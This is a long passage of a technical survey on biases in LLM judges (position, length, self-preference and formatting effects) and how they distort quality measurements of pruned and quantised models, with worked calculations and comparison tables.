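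Its main results probably still hold. Under magnitude pruning, the score fell by more than four points at 50% sparsity, far more than a change in the penalty could plausibly explain. Two pruning methods with similar scores at the same sparsity should also receive similar penalties, so comparing them is fairly safe. The exact limit of acceptable pruning is more doubtful, because Wanda missed the 5% tolerance by 0.17 points at 30% sparsity, and a small change in the penalty between the dense and pruned models could account for that.

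### Remedies and a worked pair

Suppose GPT-4 compares a dense model's answer with a compressed model's and gives these invented scores:

| Order | Dense model | Compressed model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model first | 9 | 7 | Dense model |
| Compressed model first | 7 | 8 | Compressed model |

One rule is to **swap the answers and count disagreement as a tie**, as Zheng and colleagues did for their main results. A model wins only if GPT-4 prefers its answer in both orders, so this pair is a tie. The rule doubles the number of requests and discards the score margins, even though the dense model led by two points in one order and trailed by only one in the other.

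Counting contradictory verdicts as ties also combines two different outcomes. In a true tie, GPT-4 rates the answers equal in both orders, while in an unstable pair it prefers a different answer in each order. Suppose that out of 80 questions the compressed model wins 8, loses 24, ties 20 and gets contradictory verdicts on 28. If all 48 ties count as half-wins, its win rate is (8 + 48/2)/80 = 40%. If they are left out, it is 8/32 = 25%. The loss looks milder in the first figure partly because the 28 contradictory verdicts count as half-wins. A paper should report the 20 and the 28 separately, since a better judge might resolve the 28.

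**Swap and average the scores.** Wang and colleagues extended their averaging over several explanations to both orders. With k explanations per order, the score of an answer R is

$$CS_R = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S_R^{\,i} + S_R^{\prime\, i}\right)$$

Here S is a score an answer received when shown first, and S′ is a score it received when shown second. In the worked pair, with k = 1, the dense model averages (9 + 7)/2 = 8 and the compressed model (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5, so the dense model wins by half a point. If being shown first adds a fixed bonus, the bonus cancels because each answer receives it once. The two gaps of +2 and −1 would then come from a true difference of 0.5 and a bonus of 1.5.

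Averaging the scores from both orders keeps the size of the difference between the two answers, but it can turn opposite verdicts into a narrow win that looks like a real preference. Publishing only the averages hides how far apart the scores from the two orders were.

It also leaves another effect of judging answers together. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied models that score several candidates in one prompt, and split each score into two parts:

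$$f(x, \pi) = \mu(x) + \delta(x, \pi)$$

where x is the question with its set of candidates, π their order, μ the average over all orders and δ whatever the particular order adds. Averaging removes δ. It does not make μ equal to the score an answer would get on its own, because μ still depends on which other answers are in the prompt. If GPT-4 marks a damaged answer down more harshly beside a good one, it can do so in both orders, and swapping will not reveal it.

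Averaging over every order is practical with two answers, which have only two orders, but four answers in one prompt have 24. Frohmann and colleagues tried ten random orders on sets of candidate answers and found that, for 65.4% of questions, the order determined whether the model's top choice was right. They point out that always using the same order would not help, since it only selects one of the order-dependent results. Putting a dense model and several compressed copies into one prompt would save requests but make the order much harder to control.

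**Random order.** Zheng and colleagues mention this as a more aggressive alternative. GPT-4 sees each pair once, and chance decides which answer comes first. It costs nothing extra. In the worked pair, the dense model either wins by two points or loses by one, and the expected difference is again 0.5. Any single verdict still contains the full bias, so the method only works for averages over many questions. If first place is worth b points and the order of each of n pairs is random, the bias adds an error to the mean difference with a standard deviation of

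$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a bonus of 1.5 points and 80 questions, this is about 0.17 points, a large error for a study meant to detect a loss of 0.4. Putting the compressed model first on exactly 40 questions would cancel a constant bonus, but not one that varies between questions. We also still couldn't tell which verdicts would change if the answers were swapped, because each pair would be judged in only one order.

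Asking GPT-4 several times in the same order reduces random variation but doesn't remove position bias. In the worked pair, ten more requests with the dense model's answer first might all give 9 and 7. The researcher would then be more confident of a two-point lead that the scores from the opposite order contradict.

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of sampling six explanations at the same cost. With GPT-4 as the judge, six explanations in one order gave 60.9% agreement with the human majority, while three in each order gave 62.5%. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. These gains amount to one or two questions out of 80 and would mean little alone, but both favour using both orders, which also reveals verdicts that change with the order. With ChatGPT as the judge, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly beyond three explanations per order.

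**Human review of unstable pairs.** Wang and colleagues also used the 2k verdicts to decide which pairs people should check. They calculated the entropy of the verdicts, a measure of how mixed they are:

$$H = -\sum_{v \,\in\, \{\text{win, tie, loss}\}} p_v \log p_v$$

where p_v is the share of the verdicts that equal v. Suppose GPT-4 judges the worked pair three times in each order. The dense model wins all three times when it comes first, and once in three when it comes second. That makes four wins and two losses, so H = −(⅔ log ⅔ + ⅓ log ⅓) ≈ 0.64. Six identical verdicts would give 0, and two of each kind would give 1.10, the maximum. People then judge the pairs with the highest values.

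When people took over judging the top 20% of questions (16 of 80), agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. One person judging all 80 agreed with the majority 71.7% of the time on average. The combined method cost $23.10, compared with $30 for one person.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues settled the 16 questions by human majority, which was also their standard of correctness, so those answers were right by definition. GPT-4 gave only 43 of the 59 correct verdicts behind the 73.8%, an accuracy of 67% on the other 64 questions. Before the human review it had 50 correct verdicts, so it had been right on only 7 of the 16 questions that people took over. The entropy did find questions on which GPT-4 was less reliable, but it can't find those on which GPT-4 is wrong in both orders, such as a mathematics problem where GPT-4 accepts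 the same false solution each time.

Grading one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of answers, though Xu and colleagues found that the order of the score descriptions still matters. For judges with downloadable weights, Frohmann and colleagues propose further training that shows the model the same candidates in two orders and penalises it when a candidate's scores differ. In their tests on search results, a single pass of the trained model gave more stable selections than averaging ten passes of the original. A compression team could use this method with an open judge, but not with GPT-4, because OpenAI does not release its weights.

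### Position bias in newer judges

The largest recent comparison is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, with reasoning switched off or limited where the model allowed it. For 17 of them they measured the *flip rate*, which is the conflict rate under another name, and *test–retest reliability*, the agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. The pairs came from MT-Bench and from JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. These are seven of the judges:

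| Judge | Test–retest reliability, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

The best judges are now much more stable than GPT-4 was in 2023, but it is hard to tell from these figures how much more. The MT-Bench pairs come from models as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, so many are easy to judge. GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts on 35% of pairs in a test where a single model wrote both answers. A fair comparison would test the new judges on pairs like those, or on answers from a dense model and its compressed copy.

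Repeated runs in the same order are a poor check for position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most reproducible of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, yet swapping the answers changed almost a fifth of its verdicts. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reproducible. Minimax M2.7 has a similar flip rate but much lower reliability, so some of its flips are probably random. Running each order several times can separate position bias from randomness.

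Norman and colleagues also report a directional measure, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts in which the first answer wins. Because every pair appears in both orders, an impartial judge should choose the first answer half the time. The measure ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. These figures are hard to reconcile with the flip rates. Without ties, the distance can't be more than half the flip rate, so for Qwen 3 8B it should be at most about 0.095. Ties or a difference in the calculation may explain the mismatch, but the flip rates are easier to interpret.

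GPT-4 favoured the first answer, but some newer judges favour the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of news summaries from SummEval. Among the pairs where order affected the verdict, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second 83% of the time and whichever came first 8% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second in 794 of 908 such pairs and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer order-dependent pairs, 142, and a weaker preference for the second summary. A correction designed for GPT-4 would therefore increase the bias in some newer judges.

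Small judge models are often unstable. In a test with 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. A cheap judge may save no money if the researcher has to discard half its verdicts.

Soumik, by contrast, calls position bias negligible in five judges from 2024 and 2025. The evidence is 50 pairs of identical answers, on which no judge favoured one position over the other by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The GPT-4 of 2023 would have passed this test as well, since it always called identical answers a tie. Soumik's other results show that order still mattered. The table compares one request per pair with two requests in opposite orders, where disagreement counts as a tie:

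| Judge | Ties in 400 MT-Bench pairs | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Agreement with the known winner, LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 → 54 | 66.0% → 66.7% | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 → 131 | 58.0% → 58.8% | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14 → 83 | 65.0% → 66.5% | 73.4% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 14 → 67 | 65.0% → 68.0% | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 → 51 | 63.5% → 68.2% | 80.0% → 78.5% |

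The extra ties come from pairs on which the two orders gave different verdicts. GPT-4o gained 69 ties, so a swap must have changed its verdict on at least about 17% of the pairs. Soumik explains this by distinguishing a bias towards one position from sensitivity to order, which can favour either position. The distinction is sound, but a researcher comparing two similar models has to deal with both.

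On MT-Bench, swapping the answers slightly improved every judge's agreement with people, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs, swapping lowered agreement for all five judges, and significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama. The results differ because of how ties are scored. A tie can be correct on MT-Bench, where people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, but it is always wrong on LLMBar, where every pair has a known winner.

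Let a be the share of LLMBar pairs that a judge gets right in both orders, and u the share on which it picks a different winner in each order. If the judge never calls a tie itself, the expected accuracy is

$$\text{one order: } a + \frac{u}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{both orders, disagreement counted as a tie: } a$$

If swapping the two answers changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be right, so a single request judges these unstable pairs correctly half the time on average. Judging both orders turns all these pairs into ties, which score zero, so accuracy falls by half the share of unstable pairs. GPT-4o's drop of 11.1 points would mean that about 22% of its pairs were unstable. If each tie earned half a point, as in a win rate with ties, the loss would disappear.

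Soumik advises against swapping the order of the answers on adversarial material like LLMBar. But the extra correct verdicts from a single order are lucky guesses, and the researcher can't tell which ones they are. The result is more useful as a warning about counting inconsistent verdicts as ties. When a compressed model writes a fluent solution with one false step, the pair resembles those in LLMBar, since the dense model's answer is better but the judge's verdict may change with the order. Counting that pair as a tie gives the compressed model half a win despite its error. A reference solution, or a person who checks the unstable pairs, can show that the compressed model lost.

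## Length, repetition and familiar style

*Verbosity bias* is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers that are no better. Judging each pair in both orders cancels a preference for the answer shown first, but it does not correct verbosity bias, because swapping the answers does not change their lengths. Compression can change the length of a model's answers as well as their quality, so this bias can make the measured loss in quality too large or too small.

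### Padded lists

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges prefer longer, repetitive answers, using 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the new list before the original, doubling the number of items. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

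With so few answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%, but chance cannot explain the gap between GPT-4 and the other two judges. GPT-4 had written the padding itself, so it was rejecting text in its own style.

The test shows that GPT-4 usually detects a list that appears twice when it is also given the shorter version. The test does not cover single-answer grading, where there is no shorter version to compare. It also does not cover answers that are longer because they contain more detail, needed or not, which is the more common difference between two chatbots.

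GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, favors longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with its own. A model compared with itself scores 50% by definition. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its ordinary answers rose to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Some of the extra detail may have been useful, but changing a one-line instruction should not move a model's score by 41 points on a measure of its ability.

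### Win rates at equal length

Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. For model m, baseline b and question x, the probability that the judge prefers m is

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{question}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

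Here ℓ is the length of an answer, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The function tanh levels off, so each further paragraph has less effect. The last term accounts for how hard or easy each question is for the baseline. After fitting the model, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all questions to get the *length-controlled win rate*.

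The June 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, won 15.8% of comparisons with the baseline, or 30.2% after controlling for length. Its answers had an average length of 1,140, against 2,049 for the baseline. In log-odds, the scale inside σ, the two win rates are −1.67 and −0.84. If all questions were alike, the length term would be the difference between them, about −0.84, so short answers would cut the model's odds of winning by a factor of 2.3. A value of φ = 1.1 would produce this term for answers one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, since tanh(−1) is −0.76.

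The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range under the two instructions from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, this increase is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

A serious drawback of the correction is that it can hide damage caused by compression. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a distraction from quality, which is reasonable when a developer has tuned a chatbot to be wordy. But if pruning makes a model stop halfway through its answers, the shortness is part of the damage. The regression attributes the short answers' losses to their length and raises the model's score to compensate.

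Dubois and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an attack. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the length correction raised it to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A compressed model that stops early would produce a similar pattern by accident, so a compression study should report the raw win rate beside the corrected one. Such a study also has less data for fitting the correction. AlpacaEval estimates the difficulty of its 805 questions from more than 120 models, while a typical compression study has 80 questions and a handful of compressed copies.

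### Two conflicting results from 2026

Newer judges may or may not share the taste for length. Soumik and Norman and colleagues both measured it, and five judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Soumik, preference for the longer answer | Norman and colleagues, correlation of length with verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
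| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The judges are the same, so the disagreement must come from the measures. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and treated a tie as the unbiased verdict. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share on which it preferred the shorter. By this measure three judges like length, Claude Sonnet 4 leans towards brevity and GPT-4o is neutral. (The paper's list of main claims describes a preference for concise answers in all five, which its own scores contradict.)

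Norman and colleagues compared pairs of ordinary MT-Bench answers by different models and correlated the difference in length with the judge's verdict. The largest value among their 21 judges was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that verbosity bias has become small with the one prompt they used, and warn against extending this conclusion to other prompts or tasks.

If stronger models tend to write longer answers, even a perfectly fair judge's verdicts should correlate with length, so it is surprising that the correlations are near zero for every judge. The calculation may be part of the reason. Each pair appears in both orders, and if swapping the order reverses the sign of the length difference but not the coding of the verdict, the two halves cancel whatever the judge prefers. Norman and colleagues do not explain their coding, so the near-zero values are weak evidence that the bias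 has gone.

Soumik's design suits compression better because it holds the content roughly constant, but it doesn't fully separate length from order. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and the judge saw each pair only once. A judge that always picked the first answer would score +0.36 regardless of length. Since these judges are sensitive to order when the two answers differ, order may account for some of the larger scores. GPT-4o's score of −0.04 is a difference of two pairs.

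Soumik also cut 25 answers short, and every judge, including the one that leans towards brevity, preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

### How compression changes length

In LLM-KICK, Jaiswal and colleagues inferred that compressed models repeat themselves more because the models' answers contained fewer distinct tokens. The count alone does not establish this, because a shorter answer also contains fewer distinct tokens. The following invented answers show why the total is needed:

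| Answer | Total tokens | Distinct tokens | Distinct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Copy that stops early | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Copy that loops | 400 | 75 | 19% |

Both copies have the same number of distinct tokens, but one hardly repeats itself and the other does little else.

Compression can plausibly make a model's answers run too long or stop too early. A model ends its answer by generating an end marker. If pruning or quantisation makes the marker less likely, the answer runs on, perhaps in a loop, until it reaches the length limit. If the marker becomes too likely, the answer stops early. CompressionBench found both failures in pruned models.

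Average length can hide both shorter answers and repetition loops. Suppose every answer from the dense model has 300 tokens, while a compressed copy stops at 200 tokens on 90% of questions and loops until it reaches a 1,200-token limit on the other 10%. Both models average 300 tokens. A study should therefore report the spread of lengths and the share of answers that hit the limit.

The effect of a length preference on the measured loss follows from a simple model. If a judge adds λ points for every 100 extra tokens, and the average answer has ℓ_d tokens before compression and ℓ_c after it, then

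$$\text{measured loss} = \text{true loss} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\ell_c - \ell_d}{100}$$

With a true loss of 0.4 points and λ = 0.2, a copy that writes 100 tokens more shows a loss of 0.2, and a copy that writes 100 fewer shows 0.6. Grading the dense model with the same prompt does not remove this error, as it would remove a constant bonus, because the two models' lengths differ. The direction depends on the damage and on the judge:

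| Compressed model's answers | Judge that favours length | Judge that favours brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Padded or repetitive | Loss looks too small | Loss looks too large |
| Cut off, with content missing | Loss looks too large | Loss looks too small |
| Shorter but complete | Reports a loss that is not there | May report a gain |

An endless loop does not fit neatly into the table because most judges would probably mark it down heavily, regardless of their length bias. Mild padding, such as a closing paragraph that restates the introduction, is a harder case. A doubled list did not sway GPT-4's ratings, so padding may do little to hide damage from compression. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for detail suggests that the greater risk with GPT-4 is that it marks down a compressed model for brief but good answers.

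A useful check is to compare only pairs of answers that are similar in length, say within 10% of each other. If the compressed model loses by much less on those pairs, either the judge is reacting to length or compression mostly damaged the answers whose length it changed. Someone has to read a sample of the excluded answers to find out which.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Judges can also show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour their own answers or text that resembles them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when humans voted, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the models show self-preference. They noted that a controlled test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite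 an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena to allow for quality. They had each judge compare its own answer with another model's, averaged over both orders, and defined

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

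When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (94.5%). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278 (42.5%). This difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. In one pair, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave only the list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings. The user preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own.

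A large value does not prove that GPT-4 was biased, though, because strong models get high values even from impartial judges. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and that people and an impartial judge each identify the better answer 90% of the time, independently of each other. When people prefer GPT-4's answer, the judge agrees 90% of the time. When people prefer the other answer, they are wrong more often than right, and the judge agrees only 36% of the time. The measure is then 0.54 with no self-preference at all. Finding out how much of GPT-4's 0.520 is bias would require a judge from another developer to assess the same pairs.

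The example of the blue items suggests that style plays a part, and later work has looked for the mechanism. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. Wataoka and colleagues propose a simpler cause, that judges favour text that is predictable to them. A model's own answers have low perplexity for that model, so it would favour them even if it did not recognise them.

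They tested this on six open models by grouping pairs of answers according to the difference in perplexity. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than human voters did, and the effect was much the same whether or not the judge had written the answer. Several Llama models showed the same tendency. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge in most compression studies, so applying the explanation to it remains an extrapolation.

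If the explanation holds, it has a mixed effect on compressed models. Quantisation noise can lead a model to choose an unusual but acceptable word. A judge that gives surprising text lower scores would mark this down more than a person would, and so exaggerate the quality lost to compression. Repetition is highly predictable, since a language model that has read the same phrase three times assigns a high probability to a fourth. A judge that scored text only on predictability would therefore rate loops highly, but GPT-4 rejects most padded lists, which suggests that other considerations outweigh predictability.

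Self-preference may also be partly justified, because a strong model often does write the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) examines this possibility on tasks that include programming problems, where running the code shows which answer is right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studies open-ended tasks, which have no such check, and tries to reduce the bias by changing the style of the responses and the data used in the judge's later training. Using a more capable judge is not a dependable remedy, since *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Soumik, Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no strong correlation between self-preference and capability.

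Soumik found the largest effects for formatting. Judges compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings and lists. On the scale from −1 to 1, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. If compression causes a model to drop its headings and bullet points, most of these judges would score it lower for a change that readers would hardly notice.

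### GPT-4 and GPT-4o rate each other

A study of compression provides a direct test of self-preference. Khanal and Capone (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance*, pruned Llama-2-7B and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, with an ideal response in the prompt. As a check on the judge, they also had GPT-4 and GPT-4o answer the same instructions and rate both sets of answers:

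| Judge | Answers by | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 8.31 | 8.79 | 8.84 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 8.27 | 8.52 | 8.68 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 7.29 | 7.35 | 7.61 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.30 | 8.57 | 8.72 |

Each judge rated its own answers higher than the other's on all three criteria. The average lead was 0.16 points when GPT-4 judged and 1.12 when GPT-4o judged. A real difference in quality could explain one of these leads but not both. If both judges use the scale in the same way, their biases toward their own answers must add up to 0.16 + 1.12 = 1.28 points. If the two biases are equal, each is 0.64 points, and GPT-4o's answers are better by 0.48. Khanal and Capone give neither the number of answers nor a margin of error, so GPT-4's small lead could be chance.

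Including an ideal response in the prompt did not prevent the effect. But this kind of bias does not necessarily invalidate a compression study, because neither judge had generated the pruned models' answers. The scores from GPT-4 and GPT-4o for those answers showed similar declines as sparsity rose.

Other evidence also suggests that self-preference affects scores more than rankings. Dubois and colleagues compared five models under three judges. Mistral Large won 45.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when Mistral Large was the judge, 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus was. But all three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

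### Why the baseline matters

Self-preference becomes a greater concern when the baseline comes from the judge's own family, as in LLM-KICK, where OpenAI made both GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 baseline. Let q be the quality of an answer, f its familiarity to the judge, and k the weight that the judge gives to familiarity. The log-odds that a compressed model c beats a baseline b are then

$$(q_c - q_b) + k\,(f_c - f_b)$$

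If the baseline is the dense parent, the two models have nearly the same style, so f_c − f_b is close to zero and the bias mostly cancels. If the baseline is a GPT-3.5 model, its answers may be more familiar to GPT-4 than Vicuna's, which would bias the comparison against Vicuna, compressed or not.

Take a dense model that is exactly as good as GPT-3.5 and a compressed copy that is worse by 0.4 in log-odds. The table shows the win rates if GPT-4 is impartial and if it gives GPT-3.5 a familiarity bonus of 0.6:

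| Comparison | Impartial judge | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model against GPT-3.5 | 50% | 35% |
| Compressed model against GPT-3.5 | 40% | 27% |
| Compressed model against dense model | 40% | 40% |

A reader who saw only the 27% would think the compressed model much worse than it is. Subtracting 27% from the dense model's 35% gives a loss of about 8 points, close to the correct 10. Comparing the compressed model directly with its parent avoids the error.

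The 0.6 bonus is invented, and nobody has measured how familiar GPT-3.5's text is to GPT-4. The comparison of judges by Dubois and colleagues gives only weak evidence, and it does not clearly show that GPT-4 Turbo favors a model from its own family. GPT-3.5 Turbo won 19.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 16.7% when Claude 3 Opus was, and 28.9% when Mistral Large was.

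Vicuna is also unusual because its developers trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The dense model may therefore have a style that is familiar to GPT-4. If pruning weakens that style, f_c falls below the parent's value and GPT-4 scores the change in style as a loss of quality, even with the parent as the baseline. Adding a judge from another developer would help detect this. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and, for each answer, giving less weight to any judge for which that answer is very predictable, though they did not test the idea.

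### Bias inside the network

All these experiments infer a bias from a judge's scores. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the judge's computation. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added cues that should not affect the score, such as a few filler phrases, a claim that GPT-2 had written the answer, or a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. Seven judges graded the answers with and without the cues on a scale from 1 to 10.

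Negative cues had much larger effects than positive ones. GPT-4.1 lowered its scores by 0.36 points on average for negative cues and raised them by 0.02 for positive ones. Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 1.56 points for the unfavourable reviews and 0.38 for a weak or outdated source, and raised them by about 0.16 for filler phrases. These results are a good reason to keep words such as "pruned" or "4-bit" out of the judge prompt, since a label that suggests an inferior model could lower scores as much as the compression itself does.

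The researchers also examined the hidden states of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. To find how a cue changes the hidden state, they subtracted the state for a plain answer from the state for the same answer with the cue. For each type of cue, the differences pointed in similar directions, and the pattern became clearer in deeper layers.

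To test whether such a direction affects the score, they changed the state h at one layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where v is the direction and α the size of the push. For three negative cues, adding the direction to a plain answer's state lowered the score as the cue itself had done. Subtracting it from the state of an answer with the cue brought the score back near its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. This shows that the direction can control the score, though the judge may also use other routes to a biased verdict, as the researchers acknowledge.

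A simple detector based on these directions could predict when Llama-3.1-8B would mark an answer down unfairly. On three benchmarks not used to build it, the detector scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model that read only the text scored 0.63. A compression team with an open-weight judge could use such a detector to flag verdicts for human review. The study did not test whether a judge's preference for its own writing also has such a direction, and only OpenAI could apply the method to GPT-4, because it requires the model's hidden states.

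## Agreement with people and with other measures of damage

GPT-4's biases would matter less if its verdicts still matched people's. The usual evidence for this match comes from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Zheng and colleagues excluded all ties from these figures, and their six models differed from one another far more than a dense model differs from its compressed copy.

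### What the 85% leaves out

The experts judged the same answers as GPT-4 and read nearly the same instructions, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly. The table shows the results for first-turn answers. In the last column, a verdict that depended on the order of the answers counts as a tie.

| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert | 85% of 859 votes | 66% of 1,343 votes |
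| Claude-v1 and an expert | 85% of 648 votes | 54% of 1,341 votes |
| Two experts | 81% of 479 votes | 63% of 721 votes |
| An expert and the experts' majority | 90% of 631 votes | 81% of 892 votes |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

Claude-v1 also reaches 85% agreement, although it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 23.8% of pairs when GPT-3.5 had written both answers. The calculation drops every pair on which a judge's verdict changes with the order, so inconsistency reduces the number of votes without lowering the percentage. The 85% therefore measures how good a judge's consistent verdicts are, not how often it reaches one.

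The table also allows a rough estimate of agreement on the votes that the 85% figure leaves out. GPT-4 and the experts agreed on about 730 of the 859 votes without ties and about 886 of all 1,343. That leaves about 156 agreements, or 32%, among the 484 votes in which GPT-4 or the expert called a tie. Two judges choosing at random among three verdicts would agree on 20% of such votes. GPT-4 did better than chance on these votes, but not by much, and a study of mild compression will mostly produce votes like them.

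GPT-4's lead over the experts (85% against 81%) is partly an effect of the calculation. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so agreement among them is 33%, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three, or 67%. They therefore treat the agreement between an expert and the experts' majority as the ceiling for GPT-4. With ties included, that ceiling is 81%, and GPT-4 reached 66%. (The ceiling may be a little too high, because each expert's own vote helps to form the majority.)

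When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some experts had probably overlooked a fault that the explanation identified. But a fluent argument can also persuade people of something false, and the experiment had no control in which experts read an equally fluent argument for their own choice.

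### From different chatbots to a compressed copy

Agreement also depended on the gap in win rate between the two models. GPT-4 and the experts agreed on about 70% of non-tied votes for pairs with similar win rates, and on nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The 85% is an average over all pairs, including easy ones such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B. For a lightly compressed model and its parent, agreement should be near 70% or possibly lower, since even the closest chatbots in the study differed in design and training.

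A simple calculation shows what this does to a measured loss. Let w be the compressed model's win rate according to people, without ties, and let a be the chance that the judge agrees with them on any one pair, whichever model they prefer. The judge's win rate is then

$$w_J = wa + (1-w)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If people prefer the compressed model in 40% of pairs, the measured rate is 43% with a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time, and 46% with one that agrees 70% of the time. With the second judge, a loss of 10 points from an even 50% shrinks to 4. These figures assume that the judge is equally likely to be wrong whichever model people prefer. If it isn't, for example because it favors longer answers, the measured loss can also be too large.

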